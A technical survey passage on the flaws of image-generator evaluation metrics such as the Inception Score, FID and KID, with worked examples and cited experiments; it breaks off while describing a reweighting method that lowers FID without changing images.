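The earlier maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) example with dogs, cats and birds illustrates the consequence. Dogs appear in 50% of the real photographs, cats in 30% and birds in 20%, and the classifier is always certain and correct.

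| Generator | Dogs, cats, birds | Inception Score | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the real distribution | 50%, 30%, 20% | 2.80 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 33%, 33%, 33% | 3.00 | 0.047 |
| Mostly dogs | 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.89 | 0.14 |

The generator with equal shares scores higher than the exact copy, because the score is highest when all categories are equally common, whatever their real proportions.

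Barratt and Sharma give an example in which samples from the wrong distribution score higher than the real data. The data are single numbers from two equally common classes, normally distributed with means −1 and 1 and variance 2. The classifier is optimal, and the highest possible score is 2. The true distribution scores only about 1.2, because the classes overlap and many points could belong to either. A single normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 20 scores about 1.5, and a uniform distribution between −100 and 100 scores about 1.97. Almost all the numbers in the uniform distribution are far outside the range of the real data, but the classifier is more certain of a number's class the further the number is from 0.

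The Inception Score also cannot detect copying, because it does not use real images. Lucic and colleagues note that a "memory GAN", which stores the training images, would score perfectly. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) cannot detect copying either, even though it uses real images.

### Tests on bedrooms and faces

Xu and colleagues included the Inception Score in their comparison of evaluation measures. They computed it from ResNet-34's class probabilities and reported $1 - \mathrm{IS}/\mathrm{IS}_0$, where $\mathrm{IS}_0$ is the score of the real training images, so that lower was better, as for the other measures. It failed three of their tests:

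- **Generated images.** On bedrooms, where the score improved as the share of DCGAN images grew, Xu and colleagues found that it also rated purely generated sets above real ones. On CelebA faces it got worse with more generated images, as it should.
- **Dropped modes.** The score hardly reacted to missing clusters of real images, even with almost all of them gone.
- **Copied images.** For each measure, they compared the result against training photographs with the result against held-out ones. This gap should widen as a larger share of the set consists of copied training images. It did for MMD, FID, the Wasserstein distance and the nearest-neighbour test, but not for the Inception Score.

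A small calculation shows how the bedroom result can happen. ImageNet has no bedroom category, so suppose that the classifier assigns every real bedroom to the same category with certainty. The real images then score 1. If a generator distorts a tenth of its bedrooms so badly that the classifier assigns them to one other category, the score rises to 1.38, because the errors count as variety. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

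Whether the score detects dropped modes depends on how the modes relate to the classes. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* simulated points that were each predicted with certainty to be a different class, then removed some at random. The score generally rose with the number of classes that remained. A cluster of bedroom images does not correspond to a class, so losing one may leave the average prediction nearly unchanged.

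Xu and colleagues also tested the *Mode Score*, which adds a penalty when the average prediction for generated images differs from the average for real ones. It failed the same three tests, so comparing generated images with real ones did not help when the comparison still used class probabilities.

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), which introduced FID, damaged CelebA photographs in controlled steps by adding blur, two kinds of noise, black rectangles or swirls, or by replacing faces with ImageNet pictures. To compare the measures, it converted the Inception Score into a distance that should grow with the damage. FID rose steadily in every case, whereas the converted score fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell, so that damaged images scored better than intact ones.

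### Network weights and other datasets

Two networks can classify ImageNet about equally well and still give the same images different scores. Barratt and Sharma computed the score of 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 50,000 ImageNet validation images with three versions of the Inception network:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet validation | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v2, TensorFlow | 11.24 | 63.0 | 75.6% |
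| Inception-v3, PyTorch | 9.74 | 63.7 | 77.2% |
| Inception-v3, Keras | 10.85 | 65.9 | 77.7% |

The two versions of Inception-v3 differ by half a percentage point in accuracy, but the CIFAR-10 score is 11.5% higher with one than with the other. Barratt and Sharma point out that such differences can be as large as the improvements papers report as state of the art. The table shows that scores from different networks are not comparable, but not that changing the network would change which of two generators scores higher.

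The usual procedure adds another source of variation. It divides the 50,000 images into ten groups, scores each group and averages the results. Each group has 5,000 images, only about five for each of the 1,000 categories, from which to estimate $p(y)$. Barratt and Sharma recommend computing $p(y)$ from all the images and dropping the exponential, so that the score no longer depends on the grouping.

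Grouping may also explain why their ImageNet scores are so low. They report that predictions for ImageNet validation images have an average entropy of 1.97 bits, equivalent to an even split between about four categories. If the predictions, averaged over images, covered all 1,000 categories evenly, the score would be about 1,000/4, or 250. The score would be near 63 if each group covered only about a quarter of the categories, which could happen if the program read the photographs in order of category.

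They are most critical of using the score for generators trained on datasets other than ImageNet. This was common, and Salimans and colleagues had introduced the score on CIFAR-10. The entropy of the average prediction was 4.66 bits for CIFAR-10 photographs, the same as an even split between about 25 categories, and 6.51 bits for images of random pixels, the same as about 91 categories. By this measure, real CIFAR-10 photographs are closer to noise than to ImageNet photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks, but the network's ten most common predictions for its photographs included milk can and fox squirrel. One reason is that ImageNet's categories are much finer, so the probability of "cat" is divided between several breeds.

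The network is also more certain about some real classes than others. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* measured an average entropy of 2.14 for CIFAR-10's trucks and 3.80 for its birds. A generator could therefore lower $H(y|x)$ by drawing more trucks and fewer birds, without improving any picture. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, 99.6% of the real photographs had an entropy below 0.05. The *AM Score*, proposed in the same paper, uses such a classifier and adds the average entropy to the KL divergence between the average predictions for training and generated images. Lower is better, and the minimum is 0. This removes the preference for equal class shares, but the score still can't detect a generator that repeats one picture per class.

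### Scores above those of real photographs

Researchers still report the Inception Score alongside FID, mainly for generators trained on ImageNet. *Opening the Black Box of Classifier-Free Guidance via Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports both for two diffusion models. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) also reports both, but uses them only to compare settings of the same model, because its two models come with different versions of the Inception code. Researchers also still apply the Inception Score to images unlike those in ImageNet. *Benchmarking Vanilla GAN, DCGAN, and WGAN Architectures for MRI Reconstruction* (2026) uses it as an exploratory measure for medical scans. *AEGIS* (2026) uses it for generated academic images, but cautions that it may be less sensitive for newer generators, whose images often don't fit ImageNet's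 classes.

On ImageNet, the best generators now outscore real photographs. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 232.2 for 50,000 real validation images. Every generator in its main comparison scored higher, with existing models ranging from 256.7 to 318.8. In 2018, Barratt and Sharma had suggested that a validation set's score could be treated as, in some sense, an upper bound on what a generator could achieve.

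Yang and colleagues requested 50 images of each of the 1,000 categories, so $H(y)$ is probably close to its maximum for every generator in that comparison, and most of the difference between scores comes from $H(y|x)$. If the average prediction is perfectly even, a score of 232.2 means that the typical prediction is as uncertain as an even split between 1,000/232.2, or 4.3, categories. For a score of 318.8, the split is between 3.1. The higher score therefore means that the classifier is more certain about the generated images than about real ones.

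That certainty measures realism poorly. Real photographs include dogs half hidden behind furniture and scenes with several objects, so a faithful generator should produce these too. A generator that draws only typical, clearly visible dogs would score higher while matching the real distribution less well, like the exaggerated numbers in Barratt and Sharma's example.

Even two sets of real photographs can have very different scores. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced BigGAN, reports scores for ImageNet's own images at 256 by 256 pixels of 377 for the training set and 234 for the validation set. The Inception network had trained on the training set, so it gave more confident predictions for those images. The score also depends on resolution, since the validation images scored only 166 at 128 by 128 pixels.

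The Inception Score favours generated images, but participants in Yang and colleagues' study preferred real photographs to the output of even the strongest generator tested. *Images Speak Louder Than Scores* (2025) likewise found a larger gap in quality between generated and real images than either FID or the Inception Score suggests. Yang and colleagues also deliberately over-optimised a generator for Inception-based measures. It reached an Inception Score of 660, almost three times that of the real photographs, and an FID of 2.09, but its images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours.

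## Turning two sets of features into one number

The Inception Score can rate generated images above photographs because it never compares the two. Measures that do compare them reduce two sets of feature vectors, one from real images and one from generated images, to one or two numbers. This reduction introduces errors even when the features are good.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* starts from the fact that two distributions are the same if every function in a rich enough family has the same average under both. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses only the averages of the features and of their pairwise products, which determine the mean and the covariance.

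To compute it, a program resizes every image to 299 by 299 pixels, passes it through Inception-v3 and keeps the 2,048 numbers that come out of the final average pooling. It then calculates the mean vector $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each set, with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

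The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$. If the means are 0 and 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2.

For normal distributions, the number is the smallest average squared distance that points can move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, moving each real value $x$ to $1 + 2x$ gives this minimum. Each value changes by $1 + x$, and the average of $(1+x)^2$ over the real distribution is 2.

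With several features, the covariance also shows which features tend to occur together. Suppose one feature responds to stripes and another to red, and each has mean 0 and variance 1 in both sets. The two features are uncorrelated in the real photographs but have a correlation of 0.6 in the generated images. Each feature matches on its own, but the distance is 0.21.

### The Kernel Inception Distance

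Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) as an alternative. KID is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) on the same Inception features, with the kernel

$$k(x,y) = \Big(\frac{x^\top y}{d} + 1\Big)^3$$

where $d = 2048$ is the number of features. In practice, the program draws many subsets of equal size from the two sets, computes the unbiased estimate of MMD² for each, and averages the results.

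Multiplying out the cube shows what the kernel compares:

$$\mathrm{KID} = \frac{3}{d}\lVert \Delta M_1 \rVert^2 + \frac{3}{d^2}\lVert \Delta M_2 \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{d^3}\lVert \Delta M_3 \rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta M_1$ is the difference between the two means, and $\Delta M_2$ and $\Delta M_3$ are the differences between the average products of features taken two and three at a time. For the two normal distributions in the FID example, with $d = 1$, these differences are 1, 4 and 13, so KID is 3 + 48 + 169 = 220. KID and FID values are therefore on different scales.

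The third term is sensitive to skew, which FID misses if the mean and covariance agree. But KID has no terms beyond the third. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), which uses KID on microscope images, warns that a low KID does not necessarily mean that the predictions cover the full experimental distribution. MMD with a Gaussian kernel is not limited to three terms, and a later measure called CMMD applies it to CLIP features.

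### Nearest neighbours, precision and recall

Swapping the real and generated sets does not change FID or KID, so unlike measures based on nearest neighbours, they cannot show whether a generator produces too little variety or too much.

The nearest-neighbour test that Xu and colleagues used labels each image as real or generated according to its closest neighbour among all the others. Its score is called the *leave-one-out* accuracy. With large sets of equal size, the accuracy is about 50% when the distributions match. If the generator reproduced every real image exactly, the accuracy would be 0%, because each image's closest neighbour would be its copy in the other set. An accuracy well below 50% is therefore a sign of copying.

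*Precision* and *recall* split the comparison into two numbers. Precision measures how many generated images look like real ones, and recall measures how much of the real variety the generator covers. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) introduced them for generators, arguing that no single number can separate the different ways a generator fails. It clustered the features before comparing the sets. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) showed that precision and recall under the 2018 definition are weighted sums of the type I and type II errors of the best possible classifiers, which connects them to the classifier two-sample test.

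The version of precision and recall that most researchers use comes from *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019). This method draws a sphere around each real image's feature vector, just large enough to reach that vector's $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images whose feature vectors fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real images whose feature vectors fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated images' vectors.

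A small example shows how the measures differ. Suppose there is one feature and four images in each set. In the first column below, the real values are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the generated values are 4.4, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, as after a mode collapse. The second column swaps the two sets, so the generator's output is far too varied. The spheres use $k = 1$.

| Measure | Too little variety | Too much variety |
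|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy, all images | 75% | 75% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy, real images | 50% | 100% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy, generated images | 100% | 50% |
| Precision | 100% | 0% |
| Recall | 0% | 100% |

The same thing happens with real generators. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) scored the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 at four strengths of *guidance*, a setting that pushes each image harder towards the requested category. FID and KID were lowest at strength 2 and rose on either side. At strength 1, recall averaged 0.75 but precision was only 0.4 to 0.65, so many images were unlike real ones. At strength 8, precision was as high as 0.89 but recall fell to 0.025, because the images had become nearly uniform.

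A single outlier can inflate precision or recall, because it gets a very large sphere and everything inside that sphere counts as covered. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives the extreme example of a generator that stores only the two training images that lie furthest apart. Precision is 1 because both images are real. The sphere around each image reaches the other, and the spheres contain all the training images, so recall on test images is also likely to be 1. The density and coverage scores of Naeem and colleagues are less sensitive to outliers. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) treats the usual precision and recall as the end points of a curve, which describes the trade-off in more detail.

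### A distance without a p-value

For the classifier two-sample test, the tester knows how the accuracy varies when the generator is perfect, and so can turn any result into a p-value. FID, as researchers usually report it, has no such calibration. Even two sets of real photographs have an FID above zero, and it falls as the sets grow. Chen compared CIFAR-10 photographs with other CIFAR-10 photographs and obtained FIDs of 121.0 with 200 images per set, 19.5 with 2,500 and 1.99 with 25,000.

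In the comparison with 200 images, a diffusion model that used 25 steps per image had an FID of 130.8. The score alone is not enough to tell whether the gap between 130.8 and 121.0 is due to a flaw in the model or to chance. A tester could find out by redrawing both sets from the pooled images, but published FID scores rarely come with such a test.

### Noise that scores better than photographs

FID depends only on the means and covariances of the features, so it is zero for any two feature distributions that share them. Chen kept the Inception network fixed and used an algorithm to adjust the pixels of 512 64-by-64 images of random noise until the mean and covariance of their features approached those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, lower than the 58.6 of 512 real ImageNet photographs held out from the reference set.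 On CIFAR-10, the noise scored 31.1 and the photographs 76.0. KID also scored the noise lower on the ImageNet sets, at −0.000052 against 0.0000086 for the photographs.

The small samples partly explain the gap. The algorithm matched the noise to one particular reference set, including its chance peculiarities, whereas the held-out photographs were not fitted to it. With 25,000 images, the photographs would score close to 2.

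A control experiment on the features removes most of this doubt. Chen made an artificial set of 2,500 feature vectors that form two clusters, then rescaled it so that its mean and covariance matched those of a set of real CIFAR-10 features. Its FID was 0.003, against 19.5 for held-out real features. Chen also drew artificial vectors from a fixed two-cluster distribution without adjusting them to the particular sample, so they had no advantage over held-out photographs. Their FID was 24.5 with 2,000 vectors and 2.00 with 25,000, almost the same as the 24.3 and 1.99 for real features, so a larger sample did not reveal the difference between artificial and real features.

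The proposition behind these results holds for any measure that uses only the mean and covariance. For every distribution $P$ whose covariance is finite and not zero, there is a different distribution $Q$ with the same mean and covariance. The proof has two cases:

- If $P$ is not normal, let $Q$ be the normal distribution with the same mean and covariance.
- If $P$ is normal, replace it by coin tosses. For a single feature with mean 0 and variance 1, let $Q$ be −1 or 1 with equal probability. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. With many features, toss one coin for each principal direction of $P$ and scale the result by the standard deviation in that direction.

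KID also fails to distinguish the coin-toss distribution from the normal distribution, because the average cube is 0 for both. The average fourth power is 1 for the coin toss and 3 for the normal distribution, but KID does not use fourth powers. A classifier could separate the two almost perfectly by checking whether a value is exactly −1 or 1.

Generators do not normally produce such cases by accident. When Chen reduced the variety of StyleGAN2-ADA's faces in steps and compared 5,000 of them with the generator's unrestricted output, FID rose from 5.97 to 6.97, then 22.13, then 57.89, and KID ranked the steps in the same order. Such cases are more likely when developers train or tune a generator to lower its FID.

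### A permutation test on the features

Chen's alternative, called ZID, produces a p-value. It measures the similarity between images in three ways, one based on ranks in a graph that links similar images and two on Gaussian kernels of different widths. For each measure, it adds up the similarities within the real set, $U_x$, and within the generated set, $U_y$. It then computes $W = U_x/(m-1) + U_y/(n-1)$ and $D = U_x - U_y$, where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of real and generated images.

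If the generated images are in a different region from the real ones, the images within each set are more similar to each other than they would be if the sets were divided at random, and $W$ is large. If the generated images are too uniform, $U_y$ exceeds $U_x$ and $D$ tends to be negative, so the sign of $D$ can show the direction of the error. With the Gaussian kernels, $W$ is equivalent to the usual MMD estimate.

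ZID expresses each of the six values in standard deviations from what random labels would give, and combines them into one score $S$, which one very large value is enough to raise. The program then shuffles the labels $B$ times and recomputes the score each time:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles with a score of at least } S\}}{B+1}$$

The added 1 counts the original labelling, so $p$ is never zero. With 499 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/500, or 0.002.

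Held-out ImageNet photographs scored 0.86, with a p-value of 0.328, so the test did not reject them. The optimised noise scored 17.2, higher than the score after any of the 499 shuffles. Chen cautions that the resulting p-value of 0.002 is only descriptive, because a valid p-value requires images drawn independently of the reference, and the algorithm had fitted the noise to the reference. The test rejected 4.8% of pairs of real feature sets at a significance level of 5%, close to the expected rate.

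Chen also changed real features in eight ways and tested whether each method detected the change using 200 images per set. ZID detected every kind of change at least 70% of the time, which none of the 12 established measures did. Some of them were better than ZID at detecting particular changes, such as KID when only the mean shifted. In a related comparison, with four kinds of change applied to each of two datasets, a classifier two-sample test never had a power above 0.30, probably in part because it has to set aside some of the few available images for training.

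A p-value can show that generated images differ from real ones, but ranking good generators still requires a distance. ZID gave the minimum p-value of 0.002 to each of the StyleGAN2-ADA settings with reduced variety and to every version of the CIFAR-10 diffusion model, including the one whose FID was close to that of real photographs. Because these p-values are identical, the generators have to be ranked by the size of the score.

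### The number of images

The FID of two sets of photographs falls as the sets grow because FID squares the random errors in the estimated means and covariances, and these errors shrink with more photographs. Suppose the true difference between two means is 0 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1. The estimate is right on average, but its square is always 0.01 instead of 0.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that with $N$ generated images and a fixed reference, the expected FID is approximately

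$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}_N] \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N}$$

where $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ is the value for unlimited images. The constant $K$ depends on the generator, so giving every generator the same number of images does not make the comparison fair.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the 2,048 features are independent and have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the real images, and that the generator has the right mean but a standard deviation of $s$. Then $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ is $2048(1-s)^2$. Errors in the estimated covariance add about $s \cdot 2048^2/(4N)$, an amount that grows with the generator's variety.

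| Generator | Unlimited images | 50,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too uniform, $s = 0.95$ | 5.1 | 25.2 | 108 |
| Slightly too varied, $s = 1.04$ | 3.3 | 25.2 | 116 |

The more varied generator is better, but the two score equally with 50,000 images, and it scores worse with 10,000. The effect on real Inception features is much smaller but in the same direction. When Chen moved 2,500 real feature vectors 10% closer to their mean, their average FID was 19.43, slightly better than the 19.50 for unaltered ones.

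Chong and Forsyth confirmed the formula on four types of GAN. For each type, FID plotted against $1/N$ was a straight line, but the slopes were very different. The ranking of two separately trained DCGANs with the same architecture reversed as $N$ grew. Such a reversal can happen only if the two generators' true scores are close.

Chong and Forsyth (2020) estimate the FID for an infinite number of images by extrapolation. Their program generates 50,000 images, computes FID on 15 random samples of 5,000 to 50,000 images, fits a line to the scores against $1/N$, where $N$ is the sample size, and extends it to $1/N = 0$. To check the method, they used it to predict the FID for 100,000 images, and the predictions were very close to the measured values. They also recommend choosing the generator's noise vectors from a sequence that fills the space evenly, which made the scores vary less from one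 draw to the next.

KID does not have this bias, since its estimate has the right expected value at any sample size. Chong and Forsyth suggest that its relatively high variance has kept it from wider use.

### Resizing and compression

Every image must be 299 by 299 pixels before it enters the Inception network. Shrinking a face from 1,024 pixels to 299 turns more than three pixels into one in each direction, and a correct program averages all the pixels that each new pixel replaces. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu found in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) that the common FID programs for TensorFlow and PyTorch instead used a filter of fixed width, however much they shrank the image. Such a filter skips some pixels, so fine detail such as hair becomes jagged, an effect called *aliasing*.

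They measured the consequences on face photographs from FFHQ and on StyleGAN2's imitations of them. The filters in PIL, an image-processing library, adjust their width correctly.

| Method of shrinking | Photographs against the same photographs shrunk with PIL bicubic | StyleGAN2 against photographs shrunk with PIL bicubic | StyleGAN2 against photographs, both shrunk with this method |
|---|---|---|---|
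| PIL bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel, no averaging | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

The first column of scores compares identical photographs, so every value above 0 comes from the resizing alone. Parmar and colleagues note that recent methods usually differ by less than 1 on this dataset. A researcher who takes the photographs' statistics from one program and processes the generated images with another can therefore get a difference several times larger than the one under study. In the last column, both sets of images are resized the same way, and the cruder resizing methods give slightly better scores, probably because they destroy some of the detail that distinguishes the generated images from the photographs.

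JPEG compression has a similar effect. Saving real faces of 256 by 256 pixels at JPEG quality 75 gave them an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed originals, though people could not see the difference. Compression can also improve the FID. LSUN's church photographs are JPEG files, and a StyleGAN2 trained on them did not fully reproduce the traces of compression. Saving its output as JPEG at quality 87 lowered the FID from 4.00 to 3.48.

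This agrees with the finding that trained features respond strongly to noise that people hardly notice. The choice of resizing method also changed which training stage or method had the best FID, so comparing FIDs does not remove the problem. Parmar and colleagues published a program, clean-fid, that applies the same correct resizing to every image, and recommended storing training images without lossy compression.

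### Training the same model twice

A generator's score also depends on the *seed*, the starting value that determines a program's sequence of random numbers. Researchers sometimes generate images with several seeds and report how much the FID varies, but they seldom retrain the model with different seeds.

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained SiT-B/2, a generator related to diffusion models, 25 times on ImageNet with different seeds and drew ten sets of images from each trained model. The 250 FID scores had a mean of 34.74, with a best of 33.59 and a worst of 35.69. The standard deviation was 0.137 between sets of images from the same model and 0.438 between models, 3.2 times as much. Generating more images from one model cannot reduce the variation between models.

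They then varied one source of randomness at a time and measured the standard deviation between the trained models:

- 0.336 for the noise that training adds to the images at every step;
- 0.294 for the initial weights;
- 0.221 for the order of the training images;
- 0.047 with all of these fixed, when only rounding differences between runs on several graphics processors remained.

Larger models and longer training did not remove the variation. Across four model sizes and up to two million training steps, the standard deviation stayed between 0.74% and 2.06% of the mean FID, with a median of 1.30%. When Dufour and colleagues searched for the best guidance strength for each model and set of images, the standard deviation fell to 0.67%, but eight of the 25 models moved at least five places in the ranking.

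A lucky random seed can make a method look better than it is. For the largest model, SiT-XL, the luckiest run took one million steps to reach the score that the unluckiest reached after two million. A paper that compared only these two runs could report that training speed had doubled, even though the method was the same.

Dufour and colleagues advise treating any gap below about 2% as inconclusive. That threshold is lenient for comparing two single runs. If each run's score has a standard deviation of 1.3%, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.8%, so a gap has to reach about 3.7% to be two standard deviations from zero. They measured only one family of models on one dataset, and other generators may vary more or less.

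### The choice of real images

FID measures the distance to a particular set of real images, and that set affects which generated images score well. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, using between 15 and 50 denoising steps. More steps generally gave better images according to ImageReward, an automatic score for single images. They computed FID against six sets of reference images, with one generated image for each reference image.

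FID improved with more steps on the two sets of faces, but got worse on ImageNet and on COCO and Flickr30K, two sets of varied everyday photographs. MJHQ-30K was in between.

Lee and Pak describe each reference set by two numbers. Its *density* is high when images lie close to their neighbours in feature space, and they compute it from the average logarithm of the distance to the 80th nearest neighbour. Its *effective rank* measures how many directions the features spread over. It is 4 if the spread is equal in four directions and zero elsewhere, and about 1.75 if the features spread in only two directions, three times as much in one as in the other. The last two columns give the share of the variation in FID, across the different numbers of steps, that precision and recall each account for on their own.

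| Reference set | Density | Effective rank | FID with more steps | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | −2.36 | 1,220 | improves | 95% | 0% |
| FFHQ (faces) | −2.48 | 1,243 | improves | 99% | 67% |
| MJHQ-30K | −2.74 | 1,341 | in between | 73% | 3% |
| COCO | −2.67 | 1,337 | worsens | 68% | 83% |
| ImageNet | −2.68 | 1,431 | worsens | 69% | 95% |
| Flickr30K | −2.80 | 1,341 | worsens | 31% | 85% |

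FID mostly followed precision on faces and recall on the varied photographs of COCO. A change that makes each picture better but the set less varied can therefore improve the score on faces and worsen it on COCO.

In the statistical analysis, density accounted for 70.7% of the differences between the datasets' trends and effective rank for 66.1%. These figures come from six datasets and depend heavily on the face sets. MJHQ-30K is less dense than COCO and ImageNet, so its density would predict a stronger worsening than theirs, but its worsening was weaker. There is stronger evidence that the trend depends on the dataset, since it also did so when Lee and Pak replaced FID with KID, and Inception with DINOv2, a network trained without labels. They suggest using concentrated reference sets such as FFHQ where possible, and otherwise publishing density and effective rank with the score.

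### Dividing the distance by direction

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, examined why more steps raised the FID on COCO. They used the interpretation of the Fréchet distance as a cost of moving points. If $T(x)$ is where the cheapest route sends the real feature vector $x$, and $w$ is a direction in feature space, the part of the distance that belongs to that direction is

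$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top(x - T(x)))^2\big]$$

The parts of the distance along any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole distance. If the example with means 0 and 1 and standard deviations 1 and 2 described one of two independent features, and the other feature matched perfectly, the first would contribute 2 and the other 0.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 steps, the FID against COCO was 14.6. One direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24.0% of it, and the next two for 3.8% and 2.5%. To interpret the main direction, Lee and Kim described 24 pairs of opposites, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. They used CLIP to find the COCO photographs that fitted each description best and worst, and took the difference between the two groups' average Inception features. The main direction most closely matched "composition simplicity". Generated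 pictures tended to show one clear subject, while COCO's photographs show several objects. A combination of the 24 concepts reproduced the direction only approximately, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 would be exact. The main direction in DINOv2's features had a similar meaning.

Between 15 and 50 steps, this direction accounted for about two thirds of the rise in FID, because the pictures became simpler as they improved. FID correctly measured their greater distance from COCO, but it was wrong as a measure of how good each picture was.

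## How ImageNet's categories shape the score

Inception-v3 learned its features only to classify ImageNet photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) also uses those features to judge images of faces, churches and medical scans, which often don't fit ImageNet's categories.

### One linear step from the class scores

Inception-v3 computes its 1,000 class scores $s$ from its 2,048 averaged features $f$ in a single linear step:

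$$s = Wf + b$$

Here $W$ is a 1,000 by 2,048 table of weights and $b$ holds one constant per category. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues argue that the features correspond almost directly to ImageNet's categories because so little computation separates the two.

If the features have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the class scores have mean $W\mu + b$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^\top$. A generator that matches the mean and covariance of the real features therefore also matches those of the real class scores. But a generator can match the class scores without matching the features, because $W$ maps 2,048 features to only 1,000 scores. At least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on the scores, and a difference along one of them raises FID without changing any prediction.

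Kynkäänniemi and colleagues took many snapshots of StyleGAN2 during training and computed the Fréchet distance twice for each, once on the features and once on the class scores. The two distances correlated almost perfectly, so the extra information that the features can carry made little difference for this generator. The researchers caution that this may not be true of other generators.

Training also favours only features that help the network tell categories apart, though the network can still retain other information, such as signs of artefacts.

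None of ImageNet's 1,000 categories is "person" or "face", which is a problem for portraits. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the network assigns them to other categories the picture resembles, such as "bow tie", "seat belt" or "oboe". Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call such poorly fitting categories *fringe classes* and the features behind them *fringe features*.

### Heat maps of what moves FID

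FID describes a set of images, so it has no value for a single picture. To find which parts of one picture affect it, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the mean $\mu_g$ and covariance of the features of 49,999 generated images and then added one more image with features $f$. With $N = 50{,}000$, the mean becomes

$$\mu'_g = \frac{N-1}{N}\,\mu_g + \frac{1}{N}\,f$$

and the covariance changes in a similar way. They then calculated how much FID would respond to a small change in each value of the 2,048 feature maps $A^k$, which have 8 by 8 positions and which the network averages into its features. The importance of map $k$ is the mean square of these responses:

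$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FID}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)^2$$

The heat map is the sum of all the maps, each weighted by its importance, enlarged to the size of the picture. FID depends only on the average of each map, so a change at any of its 64 positions has the same effect on the score. The bright areas of the heat map are therefore where the most influential maps are active.

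On faces generated by StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, the bright areas of the heat map, where sensitivity was highest, were mostly outside the face. They closely matched the position of the object that Inception-v3 named as its first guess, though the heat map does not use that guess. Average sensitivity over 50,000 generated faces was also highest outside the face. Among images that the network labelled "seat belt" or "bow tie", it was highest where that object usually appears. On generated cats, the bright areas covered the animal much better, because ImageNet has several categories of cat, but some background objects, such as a washbasin, were also bright.

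As a check, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used the heat map to split each image's pixels into an important half and an unimportant half, then added noise to one half at a time. Noise in the important half raised FID more.

The maps show relative sensitivity, so a malformed face can still change FID. Lee, Kim and Lee's swapping experiment had already shown that severely malformed faces raise the distance when it is computed on trained features.

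### Lowering FID without changing any image

If FID depends heavily on fringe classes, a set of generated faces should score better once it contains the right proportions of seat belts and bow ties, even if the faces look no better. Suppose one feature is 1 when a picture shows a bow tie and 0 otherwise. If bow ties appear in 20% of the photographs and 10% of the generated images, the standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.3, and the Fréchet distance on this feature is (0.2 − 0.1)² + (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.02. Keeping all 100 bow-tie images from a set of 1,000 generated images, but only a random 400 of the other 900, raises the share to 20% and reduces the distance to 0, while the proportion of malformed faces stays about the same.

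Kynkäänniemi and colleagues first matched generated images to photographs by Inception-v3's top predicted category. They counted how many of 50,000 photographs fell into each category, then drew images from the generator and discarded any whose category had already reached that count. On FFHQ, this lowered FID from 5.30 to 4.70. On four other datasets, of cats, cars, places and dogs, FID fell by 8% to 11%.

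The second experiment matched all the features together. It works as follows:

1. Generate 250,000 images with the unchanged generator and compute the features $f_i$ of each. Compute the mean and covariance of the features of 50,000 photographs.
2. Give every generated image a weight $w_i = e^{v_i}$, with all $v_i$ starting at 0. The exponential keeps the weights positive.
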